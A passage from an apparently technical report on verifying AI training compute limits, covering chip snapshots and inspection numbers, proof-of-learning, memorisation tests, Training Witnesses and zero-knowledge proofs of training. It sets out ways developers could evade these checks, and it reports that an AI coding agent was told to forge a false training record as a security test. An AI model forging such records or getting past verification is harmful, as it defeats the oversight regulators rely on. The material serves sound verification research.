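The last stage takes place in a trusted cluster, a small set of chips with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifier has to trust its calculations, and the owner has to trust that it will not leak anything. A third party could run it, or both sides could supervise it together. The check proceeds as follows:

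1. The verifier chooses which parts of the transcript to examine and gives the cluster their hashes.
2. The owner enters the data itself, and the cluster confirms that it matches the hashes.
3. The cluster starts from a checkpoint, repeats a stretch of training, and tests whether the result contains a shard close enough to the snapshot.
4. It reports a pass or a fail. After a pass, the verifier can run further programs in the cluster to see whether the training broke any rule.

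The verifier never sees the weights, the data or the settings. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs for this step but judged them too inefficient for long training runs. The strength of the scheme depends on how reliably the cluster can recognise a false transcript, which was an open question in 2023.

### When the owner has nothing to show

An owner that fails to produce a record may be hiding a violation, or may have lost the record in a disk failure. A verifier cannot tell which from the hash alone, because the hash does not reveal the missing data. An owner that has trained a forbidden model has a strong reason to lose the records that would expose it, so without a penalty for missing records, the hashes would not stop owners from hiding violations.

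Refusal therefore counts against the owner, a presumption that Baker and colleagues also find in nuclear non-proliferation. Refusal has to include more than denying inspectors entry. An owner also fails the check if it cannot find a chip listed under its name or hands over a snapshot without a transcript to explain it.

Honest owners would need good backups. Suppose a verifier inspects 750 chips a year and finds three snapshots on each. If an honest owner's storage loses one snapshot in 1,000, about two of those the verifier looks for will be missing each year. If it loses one in 100,000, one will be missing about every 44 years. Shavit partly allows for such accidents, because a failed check in the cluster or a report that many chips have been destroyed leads first to an investigation. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, from a request for clarification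 to a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty.

A state can still walk out altogether. Shavit calls the framework "fundamentally non-coercive" because every step needs the prover's continued consent.

### How many chips to inspect

The verifier has to inspect enough chips to find at least one that took part in a forbidden run and recorded a snapshot of it. Shavit's formula for that number uses these quantities:

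- *s*, the number of chips inspected in each monitoring period;
- *C*, the number of chips the owner has;
- *H*, the size of run the verifier wants to catch, in FLOP;
- *a*, the FLOP one chip can perform in a day;
- *T*, the length of the run in days;
- *T*ₘ, the length of a monitoring period in days;
- *f*, the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day;
- *p*, the probability of detection the verifier wants.

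Finishing the run in *T* days takes *H*/(*aT*) chips, which is a share *H*/(*aTC*) of the owner's stock. Some of these chips will have taken no snapshot, because the moments are random. The chance that a chip takes none in *T*ₘ days is e^(−*fT*ₘ), where e is about 2.718. The chance that one inspected chip yields evidence is therefore

*x* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)).

All *s* inspections in one period miss with probability (1 − *x*)^*s*, and a run that lasts *T*/*T*ₘ periods has to survive that many rounds. Setting the chance of surviving them all to at most 1 − *p* gives

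*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *x*)] × *T*ₘ/*T*.

This is the earlier formula for random challenges, solved for the number of challenges, with *x* in place of the share of false records.

In one of Shavit's examples, an owner has 100,000 H100 chips, and the verifier wants a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days. An H100 performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day at full speed, so the run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 percent of the owner's chips. Each chip takes an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, or three in 30 days, which gives it a 95 percent chance of taking at least one during the run. Inspecting one chip therefore has a 3.6 percent chance of finding evidence of the run.

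The formula then gives about 62 inspections a month, or 758 a year. Shavit's table lists 771, which matches the result of a common shortcut that replaces log(1 − *x*) with −*x*. The shortcut slightly overstates the number. For the same 100,000 chips, the table lists 24,300 inspections a year to catch a training run the size of GPT-3's and 60 to catch one of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

For an owner with one million such chips and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the shortcut gives just under 153 inspections a year, and the exact formula gives 138. The owner has ten times as many chips as in the previous example, but the verifier needs only about a fifth as many inspections because the run is fifty times as large and occupies 19 percent of the chips. The number of inspections depends on the share of chips that took part in the run, so the total number of chips matters only because it changes that share.

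Shavit assumes that chips train at full speed, which favours the owner. At 40 percent utilisation, the first run would need about 9,500 chips, and 295 inspections a year would be enough. Training for longer on fewer chips would not help the owner much, since each chip would face more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, even for a run 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

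If a 10 percent chance of detection would deter the prover, the verifier needs far fewer inspections, about three a month in the first example. If each chip took a snapshot only every 50 days, the pauses would be a fifth as frequent, but the verifier would have to inspect more chips, about 1,610 a year.

Shavit's 90 percent guarantee covers only runs that reach twice *H*. A snapshot from the first 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped before the limit. To get the same assurance at the limit itself, a verifier can halve *H*, which raises the number of inspections to about 1,530 a year. The same increase is needed if the trusted cluster detects only half of all false transcripts.

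Under the guarantee, detection can also come as late as 30 days after a run ends, by which time the owner may have copied the weights. To catch a run before it finishes, the verifier would have to set *H* at a fraction of the real limit and inspect chips continually.

### Where the scheme has gaps

**Older chips.** By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the necessary security features. Governments may be unable to retrofit these chips or even find them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, and calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Shavit expected old chips to matter less as new ones became faster, but every chip sold without the firmware adds to the number that the scheme cannot monitor.

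**Other kinds of work.** AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which the firmware cannot easily tell from AI training. Shavit would exempt some chips for now and would like to exempt others for teaching and small experiments. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the owner lets the verifier monitor. In the 100,000-chip example, exempting 4 percent of the chips would leave enough unmonitored computing power for the entire forbidden run.

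Several owners may collude by each contributing a few chips to one run. Suppose ten companies, each with 100,000 chips, each do a tenth of the run in the first example. A verifier that inspects 62 chips a month at only one company has about a 20 percent chance of finding evidence. If it inspects all ten at that rate, the chance returns to 90 percent, but it must inspect ten times as many chips.

Shavit suggests treating all the world's chip owners as a single prover when a state can direct its companies. In a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of chips has grown since then, and *How to Catch a GPU* puts it at 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which would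 double the workload if they were equally fast. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, however, the formula gives only about 9,200 inspections, enough work for ten people. So a worldwide inspectorate looks affordable for the largest runs but becomes expensive as the compute limit falls.

**Reinforcement learning.** A developer can hash a fixed collection of text before training starts. In much reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data during training, so the developer cannot hash it in advance. Baker and colleagues find the same problem with another safeguard, a random data order that the developer cannot choose. They suggest checking how the developer generated the data, but this is harder than comparing a hash. The gap is more serious than it was in 2023 because developers now rely far more on reinforcement learning.

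A chipmaker could leave a way to bypass its own logging firmware. Shavit recommends open designs for the chip's security components, so that rival states could examine them for themselves, but leaves supply-chain attacks as an unsolved problem. The risk of a bypass matters less when a government is checking a domestic company that buys its chips from someone else.

### What later designs kept

The ownership directory remains a common proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four include monitoring built into the chips, and three include rerunning declared workloads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because hidden data centres would be hard to detect.

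Baker and colleagues kept the trusted cluster and the idea of checking a rerun against values that the prover could not alter. But they made logging by the chips only one of six layers of verification. The others include external sensors and whistleblower programmes. Their main objection to relying on the chips' logs is that the same chip has to do the work and report on it. Chipmakers design AI chips for speed and usually cannot fix a hardware security flaw after manufacture. A separate monitoring device can be simpler, and engineers can attach it to chips already in use.

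In his June 2026 working paper, Cankaya still assumes a covert adversary and still uses hashes, random challenges and reruns of declared work, but he replaces firmware snapshots with network taps and optional checks of the chips' memory. This design suits chips already in service. It also suits the violation he considers hardest to detect, the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which may take only a few hours. Weight snapshots would be a poor way to find such jobs because, with one snapshot every ten days, a three-hour job has about a 1.2 percent chance of leaving one on any given chip. They do work for training runs that occupy thousands of chips for a month.

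Cankaya's design also does without a chip that both sides trust. He notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The records still go into a sealed room for checking, but the prover and the verifier each bring computers they trust, and no result leaves the room unless both sides' computers produce the same one.

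## How a model trainer shows which data it used

Under Shavit's proposal, the last step of an inspection takes place in a trusted cluster, where the verifier must determine whether the developer's training transcript is true. The developer claims that specific data, used in a specific order and under specific settings, produced the model's weights. A verifier that can confirm this also knows the number of training tokens, and so the run's total FLOP.

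The simplest check would be to repeat the whole training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this routinely would spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined. For Llama 3.1 405B, one check would occupy 16,384 H100s for about 54 days. The resulting weights would still not match the originals exactly, because small differences in the hardware's arithmetic grow during training.

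Practical schemes therefore recheck only parts of a run. Suppose a developer trains a model with a billion parameters for 4,000 steps, using 64 documents in each step and 256,000 in all. The developer saves checkpoint W₀ before the first step, then W₁ to W₄ at intervals of 1,000 steps. These five checkpoints divide the run into four segments. Each checkpoint stores the weights and the optimiser's running averages, at ten bytes per parameter, so the five take up 50 gigabytes.

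### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. If two companies both claim to have trained a leaked model, the thief has only the final weights, while the real trainer also has the intermediate ones. A company that hands out parts of its training to outside workers could also use the method to check that they did the work.

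The trainer hands over its checkpoints, its settings, a list of the data items used in each step, and hashes of those items. It encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it. It also signs the record and can publish it with a timestamp, which stops anyone else from copying it and claiming to have had it first. The trainer can keep the data itself until the verifier asks for particular items, because the hashes already commit it to that data.

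The verifier first examines the initial weights, W₀. Trainers usually draw these at random from a known distribution, so the verifier can test each layer statistically to see whether W₀ looks like such a draw. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, and so on back to a random start.

The verifier then retrains selected segments. To choose them, it measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints. (The distance between two sets of weights, written ‖A − B‖, is usually the square root of the sum of the squared differences.) In each pass through the data, it picks the segments with the largest movements, because honest training normally proceeds by small updates and a false record made with little compute is more likely to show errors where the weights jump.

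If the largest movement in the example is between W₀ and W₁, the verifier loads W₀, trains for 1,000 steps on the declared documents, and obtains its own version, W₁′. It accepts the segment if

‖W₁′ − W₁‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is an allowance for hardware noise. If δ is too small, honest trainers will fail when the verifier uses different chips, while a large δ leaves room for false records. Jia and colleagues suggest setting it to the average size of a few ordinary training updates, and say that a law could also prescribe acceptable values.

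Retraining this one segment takes a quarter of the original run's compute. Saving checkpoints every 100 steps would cut this to 2.5 percent, but the developer would have to store 41 checkpoints, or 410 gigabytes. Retraining also shows the verifier much of the data. If the developer trained on its documents four times, in a new random order each time, and the verifier retrained a quarter of each pass, the verifier would see about 68 percent of the documents.

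Jia and colleagues wanted a false proof to take at least as much compute as honest training, and argued that working backwards from the final weights would take at least that much. Shavit notes that by 2023 other researchers had published ways to get false records past the original checks.

### Why compliance is harder to prove than ownership

Even an unbroken proof-of-learning would give a regulator limited protection. It assumes a cheater who has the final weights and the dataset but does not know the random choices made during training. It also assumes that the cheater wants to forge a proof with less computation than training requires, since a cheater who needed as much might as well train its own model.

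A developer hiding a violation has the true transcript of its training run and can base a false one on it. Shavit also expects that it might pay double the cost of the run to avoid detection. Suppose a forbidden run costs $50 million and produces a model worth $300 million. If a false transcript costs another $50 million, the developer is still $200 million ahead. For cost alone to deter the developer, a false transcript would have to cost more than $250 million, five times as much as the training.

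Someone who falsely claims to own a model reports training that they did not do, while a developer under a compute limit has reason to leave out some of its training.

Shavit therefore defines a harder problem, proof-of-training-transcript. A solution gives the prover a procedure for training and reporting, and the verifier a procedure for checking the result. An honest prover's transcript must pass with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small. A transcript counts as false if its data or settings differ from the true ones by more than an agreed amount, measured, for example, by the number of data items inserted or deleted.

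The quality of the solution also depends on two times, *J* and *F*. The check must take no longer than *J*, which the designer wants to be small. A false transcript produced in less than *F* must have at most a 1 − δ₂ probability of passing, even if its producer started from the true transcript. The designer wants *F* to be as large as possible, preferably much longer than the original run took.

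Anyone who spends less than *F* has at least a δ₂ chance of being detected. δ₂ resembles Aumann and Lindell's deterrence factor and need not be close to 1. For the prover with *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, any δ₂ above 0.1 would be enough.

Shavit did not have a method that met this definition. One difficulty was that the verifier starts from a snapshot of a single shard of the model, so a prover might invent the rest around it. He thought this would probably be about as hard as inventing a whole transcript, but this was only an intuition.

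The verifier does have one advantage, because the prover must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run. A verifier could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. That would also make it harder for a prover to rehearse, since it cannot replicate a test it has never seen.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues dropped the requirement to verify the settings. In a proof-of-training-data, an honest prover that reports its true dataset must pass with probability at least 1 − δ₁. If a prover reports any other dataset, the verifier must reject it with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever computationally feasible method the prover used. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. A 10 percent chance of detection could satisfy Shavit's definition but would be too low for this one.

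Read literally, the definition applies even when only one document in the dataset has been altered. Choi and colleagues concede that no check that uses much less compute than full retraining can detect so small a difference, and they concentrate on lies about a substantial share of the data. They describe their tests as heuristics and do not prove that the tests meet the definition.

A good protocol should ensure that training on the declared data could have produced the checkpoints, and that the prover could not feasibly present any other data as having produced the final weights.

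### Fixing the start and the order

For the first property, the developer gives up control over the initial weights and the order of the data. It hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a random number *r* of its own choice, and hashes the result:

*s* = *H*(*H*(d₁) *H*(d₂) … *H*(dₐ) *r*).

Here *H* is the hash function and d₁ to dₐ are the documents. The result, *s*, seeds two public random-number generators. One produces W₀ and the other orders the documents. The number *r* lets the developer run several experiments on the same data.

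A verifier with the document hashes can recompute the seed and check the initial weights against it, so it does not have to judge whether they look random. If the developer later changes one character in one of its 256,000 documents, the seed changes, which changes the initial weights and the document order, so the altered dataset no longer matches the checkpoints. The documents at the end of the order stay out of training and serve as a comparison group that the developer could not pick by hand.

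Choi and colleagues argue informally that finding a seed that fits a false account would take impossibly long. They assume that different random starts lead to final weights that are far apart. This appears to be true for large neural networks but is false for the simplest models.

The method also requires the developer to have its data before training on it. If data arrives in large batches, the developer can compute a new seed for each batch. The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning.

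### Checking that the model has seen the data

For the second property, the verifier uses the fact that language models do slightly better on text they have just trained on. A model's loss on a document measures how badly it predicts the words, so a lower loss is better. Choi and colleagues define the memorisation of a document as

*M* = (average loss on the comparison documents) − (loss on this document).

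Suppose the comparison documents have an average loss of 3.20 at both W₂ and W₃. Documents from the third segment might average 3.19 at W₂, before the model has trained on them, and 3.12 at W₃. Their memorisation then rises from 0.01 to 0.08. In the experiments, average memorisation was highest at the checkpoint immediately after a document's segment, then declined gradually.

The verifier can test the declared order by sampling 100 documents from a segment and counting how many had a larger rise than the median training document. If the declared order were unrelated to the checkpoint, the count would be about 50. A count of 65 or more would occur by chance less than once in 500 trials.

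A similar comparison limits how much of the declared data the developer can have skipped. Documents that the model never trained on should behave like the comparison group. The verifier finds the rise in memorisation that only 10 percent of the comparison documents fall below, then counts the share of declared documents below the same mark. If the developer skipped half of them, that half alone would put 5 percent of the declared documents below it. If the verifier finds only 1 percent, the skipped share can be at most about one tenth:

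skipped share ≤ (share of declared documents below the mark) / (share of comparison documents below the mark).

A high ratio is only a reason to look closer. The verifier would then retrain the segment to find out whether anything was missing.

### What the 2023 experiments found

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on 8.8 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps. The training took about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual formula, nearly six million times less than Llama 3.1 405B required. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and one billion parameters, whose developers had released the exact order of the training data.

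The memorisation pattern was visible in samples of 1 percent of the data, and sometimes in samples of only 0.1 percent. It was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for use on today's systems. It weakened towards the end of training, and in the 70-million-parameter model it had almost disappeared by the last checkpoints.

The tests detected invented checkpoints because these showed no sign of recent training on the declared documents. They also distinguished an honest GPT-2 run from runs that had skipped 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data. For the smallest Pythia model, the estimate of the share of data skipped was too imprecise to be useful.

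Undeclared extra data was harder to find. Memorisation tests cannot detect it because the verifier has no copy of the hidden documents to test. In the GPT-2 experiments, adding either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent computer code to one segment made the weights move noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, and retraining then confirmed the difference. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, retraining could detect as little as about 3 percent extra data in a segment.

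That result is relevant to the small understatements of compute that regulators would struggle to detect. A provider that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but declared 9.5 × 10²⁴ would have trained on 26 percent more data than it admitted, if it reported the model's size correctly. If the hidden data was spread evenly over the run, every segment would contain more data than the provider declared, and retraining any one of them should expose the difference. But the evidence for this comes from very small models.

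Choi and colleagues report that their new tests use 1.3 percent of the original training compute. This figure covers computing losses on 1 percent samples but not retraining. In the GPT-2 run, each retrained segment would add another 5.6 percent.

The list of things the protocol could miss is long:

- a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, including copyrighted works or text that plants a hidden behaviour in the model;
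- small direct changes to the weights;
- combinations of methods that the tests catch one at a time;
- false statements about the training settings that mask other irregularities.

A verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the developer's training, which is demanding at today's scale. If Meta had saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints of Llama 3.1 405B, rerunning the training between two consecutive checkpoints would require 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the whole training of GPT-3. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about nine days.

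Choi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a way to reduce this work. The developer could retrain the chosen segment on its own chips and save checkpoints at closer intervals, and the verifier would again choose which parts to check. If the segment were divided into 100 parts, the cluster would need about two hours to check each one.

### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid the need for a second cluster by checking the steps during training. They address research fraud and sloppy comparisons in machine learning, where reviewers cannot afford to repeat the experiments, but a regulator faces the same problem.

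The design runs a second program, called the "prover", beside the training code to compile the evidence, although the developer is still the party making the claim. Neither the training code nor most of the prover needs to be trustworthy, and the design assumes that the two may collude. The exception is a small component of the prover that signs the records. The designers deliberately made its code hard to read or alter.

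At each training step, the prover program records:

- a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after the step;
- a hash of the optimiser's state before and after;
- a hash of the data batch, and a short hash of every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length within it.

Each record also includes a hash of the previous one, and the signing key changes after every step, so nobody can later remove or replace a record without breaking the chain. The first record contains hashes of the initial weights and of the declared training procedure.

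After completing the "before" and "after" entries, the signing component derives a random number from them and secret material. In 1 percent of cases, this number triggers a challenge, in which the program restores the earlier state, repeats the step with the declared procedure, and compares the results. The developer cannot tell in advance which steps will be challenged. The verifier also registers each attempted run and treats an abandoned one as a failure, so a developer cannot keep restarting until it gets favourable challenges.

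Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each row of weights by a fixed set of random vectors and hashes the few numbers that come out. If it keeps 20 numbers per row, any change that leaves all 20 the same must alter at least 21 weights in that row. The verifier can apply the same vectors to the finished model and look for the result in the chain.

The verifier holds the initial weights and optimiser state, the final weights, and the chain of records. It does not need the training data. To check whether the developer trained on a particular test question, the verifier hashes the question and searches the chain for a match. This finds only the exact sequence of tokens, so it would miss a paraphrase. Checking the chain takes one ordinary processor core and a constant amount of memory, however long the training run is.

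For the small run with five checkpoints, the four schemes would require the following:

| Scheme | What the developer hands over | What the check recomputes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Five checkpoints, settings, data order and hashes; then the documents for the chosen segment | The verifier retrains 1,000 steps for each segment it picks |
| Proof-of-training-transcript, for a snapshot taken at step 2,600 | Hashes of everything; then W₂, the settings and the documents for the next 600 steps, inside the trusted cluster | The cluster repeats 600 steps |
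| Proof-of-training-data | Five checkpoints, settings and all 256,000 documents | The verifier computes losses on 640 documents from each segment and on comparison samples, then retrains suspicious segments and a few random ones |
| Witnesses | W₀, W₄ and a chain of 4,000 step records | The prover program repeats about 40 steps during training; the verifier retrains nothing |

### What the witness costs and what it assumes

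Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to two billion parameters. The largest model was split across two H100s, and training it took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. A 19 percent slowdown would add about ten days to a 54-day run and is close to the 20 percent overhead that Shavit expected chip owners to resist. Nobody knows yet how large the overhead would be on thousands of chips.

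Repeating 1 percent of the training steps gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 false steps, and a 95 percent chance if there are 300, provided the replay can recognise them as false. In the experiments, the system detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the levels that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. It detected added data much better than the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues, who rely on retraining for such cases.

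The guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is far weaker than these results, because it has to cover changes to the weights that the compressed fingerprint misses. The replay can detect those changes only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. If such a change altered 21 weights out of two billion, the proven chance of detecting it in any one step would be about one in ten billion. A change that small may not matter. Liu and Sharma searched for harmful changes that the fingerprint would miss in a model with 100 million parameters, and found none that meaningfully altered the model's output. Those trials are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem that the system works in practice.

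The scheme also does not show how the initial weights were produced. If a developer starts from an existing model, the verifier receives that model's weights but no account of their training, whereas proof-of-learning would require a proof of that earlier training. The prover program hashes data as training uses it, so the developer does not need a complete dataset in advance. This could make the method suitable for reinforcement learning, but the published experiments cover only ordinary language-model training, and the hashes would not show how the model had generated the data.

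Liu and Sharma's most demanding assumption is that the developer cannot extract the signing component's secrets, imitate it or change it unnoticed, even though it runs on the developer's own machine. To test the software, they gave it to an AI coding agent rather than professional security auditors and told the agent to produce a valid but false record. It had not succeeded after eight hours. This evidence may be adequate for a public leaderboard of research models, but a state with professional hackers and months to prepare is a much stronger opponent. The scheme also has no equivalent of Shavit's physical inspections to find signs of tampering afterwards.

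Their formal proof assumes a stronger design, in which a cryptographic proof accompanies the component's work and the verifier does not have to trust hidden code. They chose the disguised program because it is faster, and the overhead of at most 19 percent applies only to that version.

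## How a trainer could prove a run without revealing it

Liu and Sharma's fast system works only if the developer cannot tamper with the hidden signing code on its own machine. A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove that condition. The trainer would prove mathematically that certain data and settings produced certain weights, without showing the verifier any of them. Researchers have built such proofs for small amounts of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Only a design exists for frontier pre-training, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text.

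### What the trainer proves

The public part of such a proof can consist of just four hashes, one each for the initial weights, the dataset, the settings and the final weights. The trainer proves that it knows data, settings and weights that match these hashes, and that the declared procedure turns the initial weights into the final ones.

To prove a run without revealing it, the trainer translates the training into constraints, which are equations that hold only if the arithmetic is right. If one operation multiplies 3 by 4 and the trainer enters 13 as the result, the constraint *a* × *b* = *c* fails. A proof system lets the verifier confirm that every constraint holds without seeing *a*, *b* or *c*. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes a great deal of computation.

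A proof can be quick to check without hiding anything. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in cryptocurrency often use "ZK" (zero-knowledge) for proofs that are merely short. A frontier developer would also need the proof to keep its secrets. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that even a true zero-knowledge proof of training usually reveals the training procedure, because the checking program contains it. Developers often treat that procedure as a trade secret.

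### Opening one item out of eight

In the earlier example, a company committed to 1,000 records by sending 1,000 hashes. With a Merkle tree, it needs to send only one. Suppose a dataset has eight documents, d₁ to d₈. The trainer hashes each document to get h₁ to h₈, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. Repeating this gives h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and hashing those two together gives the root, *R*, which the trainer publishes.

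Later the verifier asks for document 6. The trainer sends d₆ and three hashes: h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. The verifier then computes

h₆ = *H*(d₆),

h₅₆ = *H*(h₅ h₆),

h₅₆₇₈ = *H*(h₅₆ h₇₈),

*R* = *H*(h₁₂₃₄ h₅₆₇₈).

If the last value equals the published root, d₆ was the sixth document when the trainer made its commitment. The verifier learns nothing about the other seven documents. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the answer, so opening one item out of a billion takes 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte with SHA-256.

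A zero-knowledge proof can hide the sixth document too. The trainer proves that it knows some document and three hashes that together hash to *R* without showing the document or its position.

### What earlier systems proved

Most early systems proved inference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite one, ZKML, that took about an hour to prove a single run of an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. A later system, zkLLM, handled a model with 13 billion parameters. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, it took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that the model had processed a 2,048-token prompt.

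Training is harder to prove because the trainer must also account for the calculation that adjusts the weights. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, for image networks with tens of millions of parameters. VeriLoRA worked on models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for single steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 block of about 16.8 million weights, LoRA might train only 65,536 new ones. Proving one VeriLoRA step took 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

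Much of this overhead arises because AI chips are fast at multiplying 8- or 16-bit numbers, while proof systems use whole numbers modulo a large prime, up to about 256 bits long. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover works through the model layer by layer.

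Another approach, zkLLMPoT, takes much less computation because it skips the training steps. The trainer proves that its finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long training took, and for a 13-billion-parameter model, the operations it covers took 131 seconds to prove. But the score is weak evidence of how much compute went into the model, so this proof is no use for checking a compute limit.

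### A proof for every fine-tuning update

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) links step proofs to cover a complete fine-tuning run. The trainer starts from a public model and, before training, publishes a hash of the training rules and a Merkle root of its dataset, in which each entry also records the document's source and licence.

The verifier then needs to know that the trainer drew its batches from this dataset. In the public mode, both sides know the random seed, so the verifier can work out which documents belong in each batch. In the private mode, the trainer keeps the selection secret and proves only that every document is in the committed dataset. It can also prove that it respected a quota, such as a maximum number of medical texts in each pass through the data. This proof counts labels that the trainer attached to the documents, so a mislabelled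 medical text would not count toward the quota.

For each update, the trainer proves that the batch was admissible, that the calculation followed the declared rules, and that the optimiser's running averages changed correctly. The proof contains hashes of the model before and after the update. The hash after one update must match the hash before the next, so the trainer cannot insert an undeclared update between them. This closes a gap in the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues, which cannot find extra data that the verifier has never seen.

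Finally, the trainer merges the proofs two at a time. A run on 200,000 examples in batches of 64 has 3,125 updates, and 12 rounds of merging reduce their proofs to one.

Akgül and colleagues report that proving each update took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, depending on the size of the LoRA matrices, with texts of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, proving 3,125 updates one after another would take 15 to 27 hours. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes, and the verifier could check it in under 200 milliseconds. The proof system requires fixed-point numbers and approximations of some functions, which raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent.

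These times look several times better than VeriLoRA's, but Xia and colleagues list the model's size as unreported, so the comparison means little. The proof also starts from the public model's weights and does not cover the training that produced them, which uses most of the compute that a law would count.

### A design for frontier pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design for this larger problem in June 2026. It covers dense models, and they calculate its overhead for Llama 3.1 405B. The trainer would prove only randomly chosen parts of the run, but would have to commit to enough of the run that it could not invent those parts afterwards.

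Before training, the trainer publishes one hash that covers the Merkle root of the dataset, the root of the initial weights, and the hash of a detailed description of a training step. The description lists the model's layers, the number formats, the random seeds and how the chips exchange data. The checking program is public and works for any model. It reads the description as a secret input, so the training procedure stays private, but the verifier could still infer the model's number of layers and approximate scale.

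The trainer must be able to repeat any step and get exactly the same numbers. Normally it can't, because chips round after each addition and the order of additions varies from run to run. For example, in the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The design therefore fixes the order of every addition, which slows the chips down.

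**Hashes of intermediate results.** At each training step, the chips compute a Merkle root for each of six sets of numbers in every layer, including the layer's input and output. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so one step produces 756 roots. The trainer publishes the roots in a chain, and the verifier signs the end of the chain to fix its contents.

Before training, the verifier also commits to its challenges by publishing the hash of the random seed that will determine them, so it cannot change them after seeing the record. It reveals the seed only after signing.

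**An outside record of network traffic.** Everything committed so far comes from the trainer, which could train a small, permitted model on a few of its chips, commit to every number correctly, and use the rest for something else. It could also submit a consistent record of work that the cluster never did. The proofs would be valid in both cases.

The design therefore includes a device on the network that hashes the data passing between servers. Suppose one server holds the first layer of a model and sends that layer's output to a second server. The trainer commits to this output in one Merkle tree, and the device commits to the bytes that passed over the cable in another. When the verifier picks one number from the output, the trainer must prove that the same number appears in the expected place in both trees. The device can't monitor traffic between chips inside a single server, and the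 security analysis doesn't cover collusion between the trainer and the device.

The trainer needs the weights from a step to answer a challenge about it. For Llama 3.1 405B, the weights from 100 steps take up 81 terabytes, not counting the optimiser's running averages.

If the verifier reveals its seed only at the end, it may ask about any step in the run. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps of a run would take 81 petabytes. The trainer could instead rebuild them from occasional checkpoints, since the arithmetic is repeatable. It could also divide the run into short windows and finish the challenges for each window before deleting its weights. If the trainer cannot produce something the verifier asks for, the trainer fails, and the verifier does not draw a replacement.

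### Proofs at the start, during the run and of the total

The first proof comes before the main run. The verifier picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the trainer performs one complete training step on them and proves the result. The proof shows that the declared procedure works on the declared data and weights, but it does not cover later steps.

During or after the run, the verifier challenges individual steps. Nearly all the work in a step is matrix multiplication. One such multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, for a text of 2,048 tokens, produces about 33.6 million numbers, each a sum of 16,384 products. The trainer repeats the step on ordinary chips and supplies the results. Proving them all would take far too much computation, so the verifier picks 4,605 at random, and the trainer proves that it calculated those correctly, including the rounding.

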